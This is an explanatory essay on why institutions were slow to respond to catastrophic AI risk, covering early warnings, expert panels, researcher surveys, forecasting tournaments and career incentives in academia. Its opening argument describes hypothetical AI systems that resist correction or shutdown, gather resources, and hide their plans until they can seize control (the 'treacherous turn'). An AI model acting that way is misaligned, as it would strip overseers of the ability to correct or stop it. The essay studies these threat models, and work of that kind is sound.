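# Why established institutions were slow to take catastrophic AI risk seriously

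## What the warnings said and how to tell whether an institution took them seriously

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry appeared in fiction before the technology existed, in works by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) traces it from there to Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1966. Wiener thought it would be hard to ensure that "the purpose put into the machine" matched what people actually wanted. Good added that a machine able to improve its own design might do so very quickly and escape human control as a result.

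From 2000 a small number of writers and scientists argued that catastrophic AI risk was a practical problem and that established institutions ought to work on it. Most governments, universities, armed forces and churches took many years to react. By late 2026 most discussed the danger, but few had required anyone to act on it. Observers disagree about why they were slow, and some deny that the response was late.

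### The argument in steps

The core of the case has changed little since 2000:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at most or all intellectual work.
2. The goals of such a system may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. A capable system with the wrong goals may resist correction.
4. If it resists successfully, people may not get a second attempt.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. The Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page illustrates why superior ability should matter so much by comparing humans with gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and humans could end up in the gorillas' position.

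The claim about goals does not assume that the machine is malicious. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) gave the example of a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. To get the answer, it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing the person who asked and everyone else. Bostrom later argued that a system's ability does not determine its goals, in reply to the objection that such a clever machine would know better. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists this claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, among his premises.

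An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction, because it will probably not reach that goal if someone switches it off or reprograms it. Money and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. A system that is still too weak to resist has a reason to wait. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described an AI that hides its plan until nobody can stop it, and called this a "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good behaviour later, which is a problem for any institution that learns about dangers by watching for damage.

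An AI catastrophe would differ from other technological accidents because it would be irreversible. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by suffering many of them, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that trial and error is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

A sceptic can doubt any of the four claims. Someone who gives each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with about a 6 percent chance that all four are true. In 2002 Bostrom put the chance of existential disaster from all causes combined at 25 percent or more, and he argued that even 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because of what is at stake. Multiplying the odds gives a result only as reliable as the odds themselves, and in 2002 there was little to base them on.

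Some warnings also describe a slower catastrophe in which no machine schemes against people. People hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society depends on them so heavily that turning them off would be ruinous. Critch and Russell describe such a case, in which automated companies trade mostly with one another. Competition pushes out human managers, though no single company intends any harm. The companies gradually stop serving human needs, and by the time people agree that this has happened, they rely on the companies for food and water.

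### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In misuse, the system does what its user asks, and the user wants to do harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the assessment that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit, puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". A third category covers systemic effects, such as those on jobs.

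Police, export controllers and arms negotiators have long dealt with dangerous people, and can treat AI as one more tool they might use. But loss of control can happen even to a careful operator with good intentions. A ministry might therefore do a lot about AI-assisted weapons and nothing about loss of control, and anyone who counted all its "AI safety" measures together would miss that.

In practice the boundary is not always sharp. Critch and Russell sort large-scale harms into six types by who is accountable and what they expected. The types range from harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, through effects bigger than a system's makers expected, effects worse than they expected, and harm they foresaw but went ahead with anyway, to weaponization by criminals and by states. An arms race can also turn a danger of misuse into a danger of accident, as Bostrom noted of nuclear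 arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

Official definitions of loss of control differ too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from the 2026 international report, under which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording could cover a failure that engineers repair within a day. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers.

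Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, responded to this confusion by proposing three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They worry that without such distinctions officials will raise alarms over small failures and make people sceptical of warnings about large ones. Anyone dating an institution's response also needs to know which degree its drafters meant by "loss of control", because the phrase alone proves little.

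### The early texts, 2000 to 2014

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy was an insider who had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology (Karin, 2000). He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, because their products might copy themselves (Joy, 2000). He expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that intelligent robots might exist by then. Much of the essay is about misuse, especially the possibility that small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Joy introduces loss of control with a long quotation about people gradually becoming dependent on machines, which he discovered was written by the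 terrorist Theodore Kaczynski.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed within months, on 27 July 2000 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. According to MIRI, as the institute has been called since 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it to *accelerate* progress towards smarter-than-human AI, so it is not quite right to count its founding among the first warnings, as people often do. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that.

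Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the vocabulary, defining an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth in his rough ranking of sudden extinctions, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. An official might well have stopped reading there. Later in the paper, Bostrom argued that it was desirable to get superintelligence *early*, since it could help against the other dangers. He also complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. Bostrom (2009) could still count only three serious books and one major paper, his own, on the subject in recent years.

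One of those books was *Catastrophe* (2004) by Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge and one of the most established figures in the early literature. A hostile review in Mises Daily quoted his fear that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". But according to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner quickly set such machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance, and concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. He did not treat AI as an urgent risk, even though his book was about the neglect of catastrophic risks.

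In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case at book length. It joined the claims about ability, goals and resistance into one argument and discussed how to keep a superintelligent system under control. It also reached readers whom the earlier texts had not. *The Economist* ended its review by granting that the implications "deserve hard thinking", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

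The apparent length of the delay depends a good deal on which of these texts it is measured from. The first intergovernmental summit on AI safety, in November 2023, came 23 years after Joy's essay and nine years after *Superintelligence*. Measuring from *Superintelligence* is fairer to institutions, which could hardly have acted on an essay mostly about other technologies or a ranking that put AI fourth. Still, the authors had asked for research and public debate long before 2014, so the earlier date is fairer to them.

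### Four levels of response

"Taking the risk seriously" can mean anything from a line in a speech to a law with fines, so this section separates it into four levels and dates when an institution reached each one. An institution reaches *mention* when it names the danger in its own voice, and *study* when it commissions or carries out work on it. It reaches *stated policy* when it adopts a position on what it or others should do, and *binding duty or dedicated money* when somebody must act or a budget exists for the purpose.

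Joy had co-chaired a presidential committee and Posner was a sitting judge, but each wrote for himself and not in an institution's own voice, so neither text counts as a mention by the US government or its courts. Vague statements are harder to classify. Critch and Russell report that in 2018 the Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged a conference to make sure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". This may refer to loss of control in the sense above, to dependable products, or to control by the state, so it is a doubtful mention at best.

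The summits that began at Bletchley Park in England show that governments can mention and study a risk without imposing binding duties to address it. In November 2023 the governments there issued a declaration that mentioned "issues of control" among the risks of the most advanced AI. They also asked for a scientific study of the risks, which was published in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts and advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Stated policy is harder to find, since the report by design makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that most efforts to manage the risks remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. More than two years after the declaration, the summits themselves had put no developer under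 a legal duty.

Individual members of the group went further. The United Kingdom pays for an AI Security Institute, whose staff ran the report's secretariat, so it reached the "dedicated money" level without imposing a duty on any company. California, which is not a party to the summits in its own right, moved fastest. Stix and colleagues trace the path from a 2025 expert report that mentioned loss of control to Senate Bill 53, enacted the same year, which includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A long gap between the first level and the last is common but not inevitable, though California could draw on years of others' work.

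### The rival explanations

The early authors already had theories about why so few people listened. Joy thought there was "no profit in publicizing the dangers". Bostrom blamed the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and a reluctance to think about anything so depressing. Posner, in the summary of Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, held that false prophecies of doom wear out the audience and that scientific jargon baffles it. The explanations now on offer are more specific:

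- Waiting was reasonable, because the evidence was thin.
- Academic careers discouraged the subject, so the disciplines that governments consult had little to tell them.
- Institutions judged the messengers, who often lacked the rank or record that makes a claim credible to people unable to check it.
- Mandates, the tasks and powers that founding rules or sponsors give an institution, left bodies such as the United Nations no room for it.
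- Legislators looked to the next election and split responsibility for AI among many committees and agencies.
- States put rivalry first, and their armed forces feared falling behind more than they feared losing control.
- Institutions, churches among them, understood the new danger in terms of older ones and so missed what was new.
- Private donors, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide where giving does most good, paid for the field and so crowded out other funders.
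- Companies used their influence to keep the issue off the agenda, while harms that AI was already causing competed for the same attention.

Most of these explanations can be true together, and some reinforce each other. For example, a young researcher has more to lose by taking up a subject when the evidence for it is thin. The exception is the claim that waiting was reasonable, which denies that there was any failure to explain. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The dates when institutions acted offer a partial test. If they were sensibly waiting for evidence, they should have moved soon after it improved, and at roughly the same time. Long delays after that, much longer at some institutions than at others, would suggest that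 careers, mandates or rivalry held them back.

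## The view that waiting was reasonable because evidence was thin

Evidence was thin before about 2012, which fits the view that institutions were sensibly waiting for more. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the computer scientist Bart Selman described Stanley, a driverless car that researchers celebrated in 2005, as driving around "blind", because machines could not yet interpret visual input. On a standard test of labelling photographs, the best program got 26 percent wrong in 2011, when people got about 5 percent wrong, but only 3.5 percent wrong by 2015, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates US science policy.

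The council also recalled that earlier forecasts had done badly. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012 found that most forecasters expected human-level AI within twenty years, regardless of when they were writing. Another review found that technology forecasts in general were rarely better than coin flips beyond ten years. An official who heard in 2005 that thinking machines might arrive by 2030 therefore had good reason to discount the claim.

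The case for danger also rested on thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that converts the solar system into computing hardware. Nobody could test a claim about the goals of a system that did not exist. The argument still has many steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence for one step does not support the rest. People live in scattered places and adapt, so an account of extinction has to explain both how the disaster would begin and why rescue and recovery would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk seriously but warn against treating such scenarios as established forecasts.

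Officials also have limited attention, and if they act early they may focus on the wrong thing. Selman noted that his field did not foresee the success of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, and that many researchers had given up on them. A safety programme that began in 2005 would probably have spent much of its money on types of AI that nobody went on to build. Officials also had to think about epidemics and nuclear weapons, and there was plenty of evidence for those dangers.

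### What the expert panels concluded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and about large-scale loss of control. The panel nevertheless wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

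The panel's reasons mostly concerned the pace of progress. The biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained the power to alter genes, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that AI researchers found a little disappointing. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fear of losing control mainly to laypeople, futurists and novelists. The group that studied the issue proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. But the interim report of August 2009 does not include that explanation, put a number on the likelihood, or address the argument that a capable system would resist correction.

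Selman later said that the panel's members had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", but that five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort, which made many older planning and reasoning techniques usable in the real world. This fits the view that waiting was reasonable, since at least some experts changed their minds in response to new evidence.

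Two influential reports from 2016 show little sign of the change. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (September 2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its panel of seventeen experts wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own and that nobody was likely to do so soon. They added that existing systems each did one task and took years of specialised work to build.

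The panel considered only life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and excluded military uses, so the finding has little bearing on what might happen later or elsewhere. It also said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, which is a far larger claim, and gave no support for it there. The panel called inappropriate regulation "a tragic mistake", but it also wanted every level of government to acquire technical expertise and wanted more spending on research into fairness, security, privacy and social effects.

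In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council came closest to an official policy of waiting. It held that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Its main reason was that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund longer-term research. The JASON group of scientists, which advises the Pentagon, took a similarly relaxed view of long-term concerns soon afterwards.

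This argument is better than pointing to thin evidence alone, because it could hold even if the danger were large. It fails if some precautions take a long time to prepare. Treaties and inspectorates take years to set up, so a government that expects to need them has a reason to start early.

The council was less careful about dates. It said machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence across the board within 20 years, and that the private-sector consensus put general AI at least decades away. But it also cited a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in which half the experts thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Even odds by 2040 are hardly consistent with "very unlikely" by 2036. The survey's respondents also put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity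 at about one in three, a figure the council left out. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, guessed that White House staff knew they were understating the technology's impact and wanted to avoid alarming the public.

The three verdicts were also less independent than they look. Stanford's project was modelled on the AAAI panel, Horvitz sat on the project's oversight committee, and the council cited both the panel and the project. An official who treated these as three separate expert opinions in favour of calm was partly counting the same people more than once.

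To its credit, the council asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. Some named a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Others named a single method that could replace several separate ones, or "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly pick up Chinese and French, or write poetry in Russian. In 2023 household robots were still far from that standard, but large language models could translate, write poetry and write code, and had learned all three by much the same method. Anyone who accepted the council's reasoning in 2016 therefore had grounds to reconsider the question by 2023 at the latest.

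### What researchers and forecasters estimated

Surveys are a useful check on small panels, which can misrepresent a field. The research group AI Impacts surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which received 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the people contacted. The survey asked one random group for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second group estimated the chance of the same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI, and a third estimated the chance of it within 100 years.

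| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 149 AI researchers, 2022 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no time limit | 5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 5% |
| 162 AI researchers, 2022 | The same outcome through inability to control AI | 10% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
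| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

These estimates are rough. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median. Respondents also expected machines to do every *task* better than people by 2047 but every *occupation* only by 2116, which is hard to make sense of. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Averages also hide disagreement: the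 mean answer to the first question was 16.2 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the first question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who complete a survey about it. Many skilled machine-learning researchers have also had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, according to Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, so any low estimates they give may not reflect a considered rejection of the argument for AI risk.

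Still, the surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that the field as a whole saw nothing to worry about. In 2016, the year of the Stanford and White House reports, AI Impacts asked 232 researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median answer was about even, and it was the same in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released between those last two surveys, and the expected date of machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, but the median estimate of extinction risk stayed at 5 percent. If that figure was enough to justify official attention in 2023, researchers had already given it before the events that prompted the attention.

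AI researchers may be poor forecasters or overrate their subject's importance. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate near-term predictions. It rewarded participants for accuracy and persuasive arguments. After months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure.

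The institute then tried again with 22 people it picked because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. This is some of the best evidence available to a sceptic, because the people with the strongest forecasting records heard the case at length from those who believed it and were not persuaded.

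By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's near-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the specialists had done about equally well overall, so the superforecasters' record gave them no general advantage. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These results weaken the case for deferring to superforecasters on AI risk, especially if their low estimates of the danger depended on expecting slow progress. They do not show that the specialists are right about extinction, since a person can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

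Newer forecasts suggest that the risk depends heavily on how fast AI advances. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 percent if by then it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

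### How much evidence justifies action

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accused its editors of forgetting an elementary rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Price argued that, for the same reason, people who want to set a catastrophic risk aside should carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to look into it.

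Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual rate nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is 38,000 times higher. Their figure is a risk per century and Price's is a risk per flight, but the gap is so wide that this difference hardly matters.

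Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding a high standard of proof can prevent it from being met, because governments that wait for evidence do little to produce any, and companies with an interest in the outcome hold much of what exists. They recommended that the first rules on AI aim to gather information. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026, raised much the same "evidence dilemma" as Bengio and colleagues.

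A rough calculation shows how the argument for early study works. Suppose that from 2009 governments had together spent $100 million a year for ten years on studying the risk, or $1 billion in all. (The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 alone.) Take the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the chance of extinction, assume that the work would have cut this by one hundredth of itself, and count only the 8 billion people alive today:

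8,000,000,000 × 0.0038 × 0.01 = 304,000 expected deaths avoided

That comes to about $3,300 per death prevented. The cost falls to $250 with the surveyed researchers' estimate of 5 percent and rises to roughly $10,400 with the sceptical group's 0.12 percent. All three figures are far below the $10 million or so that US regulators commonly accept to prevent one death.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed one-hundredth reduction in risk, which is made up. Research on the wrong kind of machine might have achieved nothing, and if a programme that began in 2016 would have done as well, the seven extra years were worth little. Early interest could even have done harm by attracting people to build dangerous AI, as the Singularity Institute originally set out to do. However, at $10 million per death, the programme pays for itself if it avoids 100 expected deaths, which means reducing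 the superforecasters' risk by about one part in 300,000. A sceptic who accepts these figures can reject early study only by believing that it would have been almost entirely useless, or harmful.

Most sceptics would reject the method instead. In the thought experiment known as "Pascal's mugging", a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers his victim a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for the victim's wallet today. However unlikely the victim thinks the reward is, the mugger can keep raising it until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet's contents. A sceptic can say that the calculation above has the same form, because any made-up probability will justify a budget when multiplied by eight billion deaths. Institutions that reasoned this way would have to investigate every speculative danger anyone could describe, including the possibility that we live in a simulation that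 gets shut down, which Bostrom ranked above badly programmed superintelligence in 2002.

Price accepted that the objection is reasonable in general but thought it irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are nowhere near tiny. That was a good answer in 2023, when large surveys were available and leading scientists were signing warnings, but a weaker one in 2009, when the obvious experts to consult had just expressed scepticism at Asilomar. The sceptic can also reply that an estimate of 5 percent is a guess, and that if such guesses change almost a million-fold with the wording of a question, they cannot settle whether the probability is tiny.

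Thin evidence is a better reason to delay expensive measures than to delay study. Investigating a strange fear can take little effort, and an institution doesn't have to believe in the danger to do it. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a few physicists whether its new particle collider might destroy the Earth, and they wrote a short paper explaining why it would not. No short paper could have settled the question about AI, but that is a reason for more study.

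### Declining to regulate and declining to study

Thin evidence is a much better excuse for having no rules than for having no research. Rules that slow AI also reduce its benefits, which may be very large. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) looks for the highest probability of doom that a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. A planner who did not know what to regulate in 2009 or 2016 could reasonably have left AI unregulated. Research does not reduce that growth, and it helps show which rules, if any, would do more good than harm.

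The panels that governments could cite to justify staying calm took much the same position. In 2009 the AAAI panel wanted more work on verifying how complex systems behave. The White House council called for research on the long-term challenges, regular reports on milestones to senior officials, and companies to keep the government informed. Researchers surveyed in 2023 leaned the same way. Of those asked, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, though they did not generally think aligning AI with human intentions was more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI.

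Study and regulation became harder to separate as the technology moved into private companies. The council had warned in 2016 that competition might make the laboratories more secretive and therefore harder to monitor. Where companies hold the evidence, a government may have to require them by law to report it just to learn what is happening, which is the kind of rule Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had in mind. Earlier, paying for research and tracking milestones required no new law, and the council had recommended both in October 2016. Governments did not jointly ask for a scientific study of the risks until the Bletchley summit seven years later.

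## The view that careers discouraged the subject, and the record of the academic disciplines

A government that wanted to study catastrophic AI risk in 2010 or 2016 would normally have turned to the universities, but very few people there worked on it. One explanation is that working on the subject hurt an academic's career.

### How careers steer research

A young researcher usually has a few years on temporary contracts in which to win a permanent post. Hiring committees look at publications and grants, and established researchers in the same field decide who gets them. They are most confident judging work that resembles their own. A paper on a danger that the field does not recognise has no obvious journal, few qualified reviewers and few colleagues who might cite it. Its author ends up with a weaker record, while any benefit is spread over the whole world. *AI Research Considerations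 for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Jason Matheny's 2007 point that extinction risks are market failures, in which "an individual enjoys no perceptible benefit from his or her investment". Each person who avoids the subject also leaves the next one with fewer reviewers and collaborators, so it can stay unrecognised for years even if many people privately think it matters.

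Researchers do sometimes risk their careers on unfashionable ideas. In 2009 the conventional wisdom about neural networks was still that "they don't work", but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on them and later shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They stood to gain a great deal personally if they were right. A researcher who correctly warns of a catastrophe gets no comparable reward, and if people heed the warning and avert the catastrophe, the researcher cannot point to it as proof.

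People can lose standing just for examining a topic that scientists regard as disreputable, even if they only want to check the claims. The philosopher Huw Price, writing about cold fusion, called this a "reputation trap".

AI researchers had a further reason to be careful, because their field had been through two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fall away, usually after researchers have promised too much. Britain cut its support in the 1970s after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that the field had not delivered. A second slump came in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules. As late as 2008, some people expected a third winter in the 2010s. A warning that AI might overpower humanity is also a claim about how capable AI will become, and to people who remembered the winters it sounded like the hype that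 had hurt them before.

The winters also changed what researchers thought their job was. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for *New Scientist* in April 2023, Krueger argued that after several failed hype cycles most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as autonomous driving. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in a passage reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, similarly says that researchers came to see the pursuit of general intelligence as the youthful enthusiasm of an immature field. Someone who spends a career improving image recognition has little reason to ask what happens when machines outthink people, even without any fear of what colleagues would think.

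### What researchers said about their silence

In the preface to ARCHES, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They offered four historical reasons:

- Existential safety involves so many present and future people that a single researcher can hardly pursue it alone.
- Computer scientists had no culture of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
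- Most of the relevant work also applied to smaller safety problems, and authors explained it through those because they were more concrete.
- The idea had first become popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

Only the association with science fiction is plainly a matter of reputation. Some of the silence was a matter of labelling, because researchers habitually explained their work through smaller problems. A paper on how to switch off a robot safely, for example, might bear on extinction without using the word. Critch and Krueger listed impaired discussion of existential safety among the social conditions that could themselves lead to disaster.

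Computer science as a whole, not only AI, lacked a culture of writing about harm. In 2018 the Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career computer scientists, called this "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse" and compared it to doctors describing only the benefits of a treatment. The group wanted peer reviewers, who had discouraged such writing, to require an account of negative effects. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, began asking authors for statements of broader impact in 2020.

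David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that he began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013 largely because he feared human extinction. He thought the experts might have good reasons for calm, might look forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have considered the risk. He found that most had not considered it. When he told labmates over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy.

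Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the argument harder to avoid. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed fears about AI to people reading too much science fiction and sent his research group a radio interview in which he played them down. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger writes that virtually everyone he raised the subject with in this period mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. By about 2016, most of the mockery had given way to a polite lack of interest, which he found stranger.

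This is one campaigner's recollection, written more than a decade later. Common Dreams lists him as an assistant professor at Montreal, so the mockery did not end his career. But people who dropped the subject to protect their careers are unlikely to publish memoirs about it, so stories like Krueger's come mainly from people who persisted.

Bengio's explanation of his earlier position has little to do with his career. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalled thinking that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and he assumed that advanced AI would work quite differently, which made it hard to design safeguards in advance. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument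 about losing control, but carried on "somehow looking the other way". ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

He also said that most researchers want to think their work does good and find it painful to consider that it might be greatly destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. This motive is distinct from disbelief and from fear of colleagues, and a permanent post does not protect against it. If anything, an eminent scientist has more of a life's work at stake.

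### The Gates interviews

Memoirs come from unusual people, so interviews with ordinary researchers are a useful check. In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates of Stanford University interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who already cared about them. In each 40- to 60-minute conversation, Gates presented the main arguments for concern and debated the researcher's replies.

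About 75 percent of the researchers thought humanity would eventually build advanced general AI, and roughly a third of those expected it within 50 years. In a talk on the early results, Gates (2022) reported that most of the researchers had never thought about the world 50 years ahead, and said that researchers have no incentive to. About three quarters had heard of "AI safety", but only about two in five had heard of "AI alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

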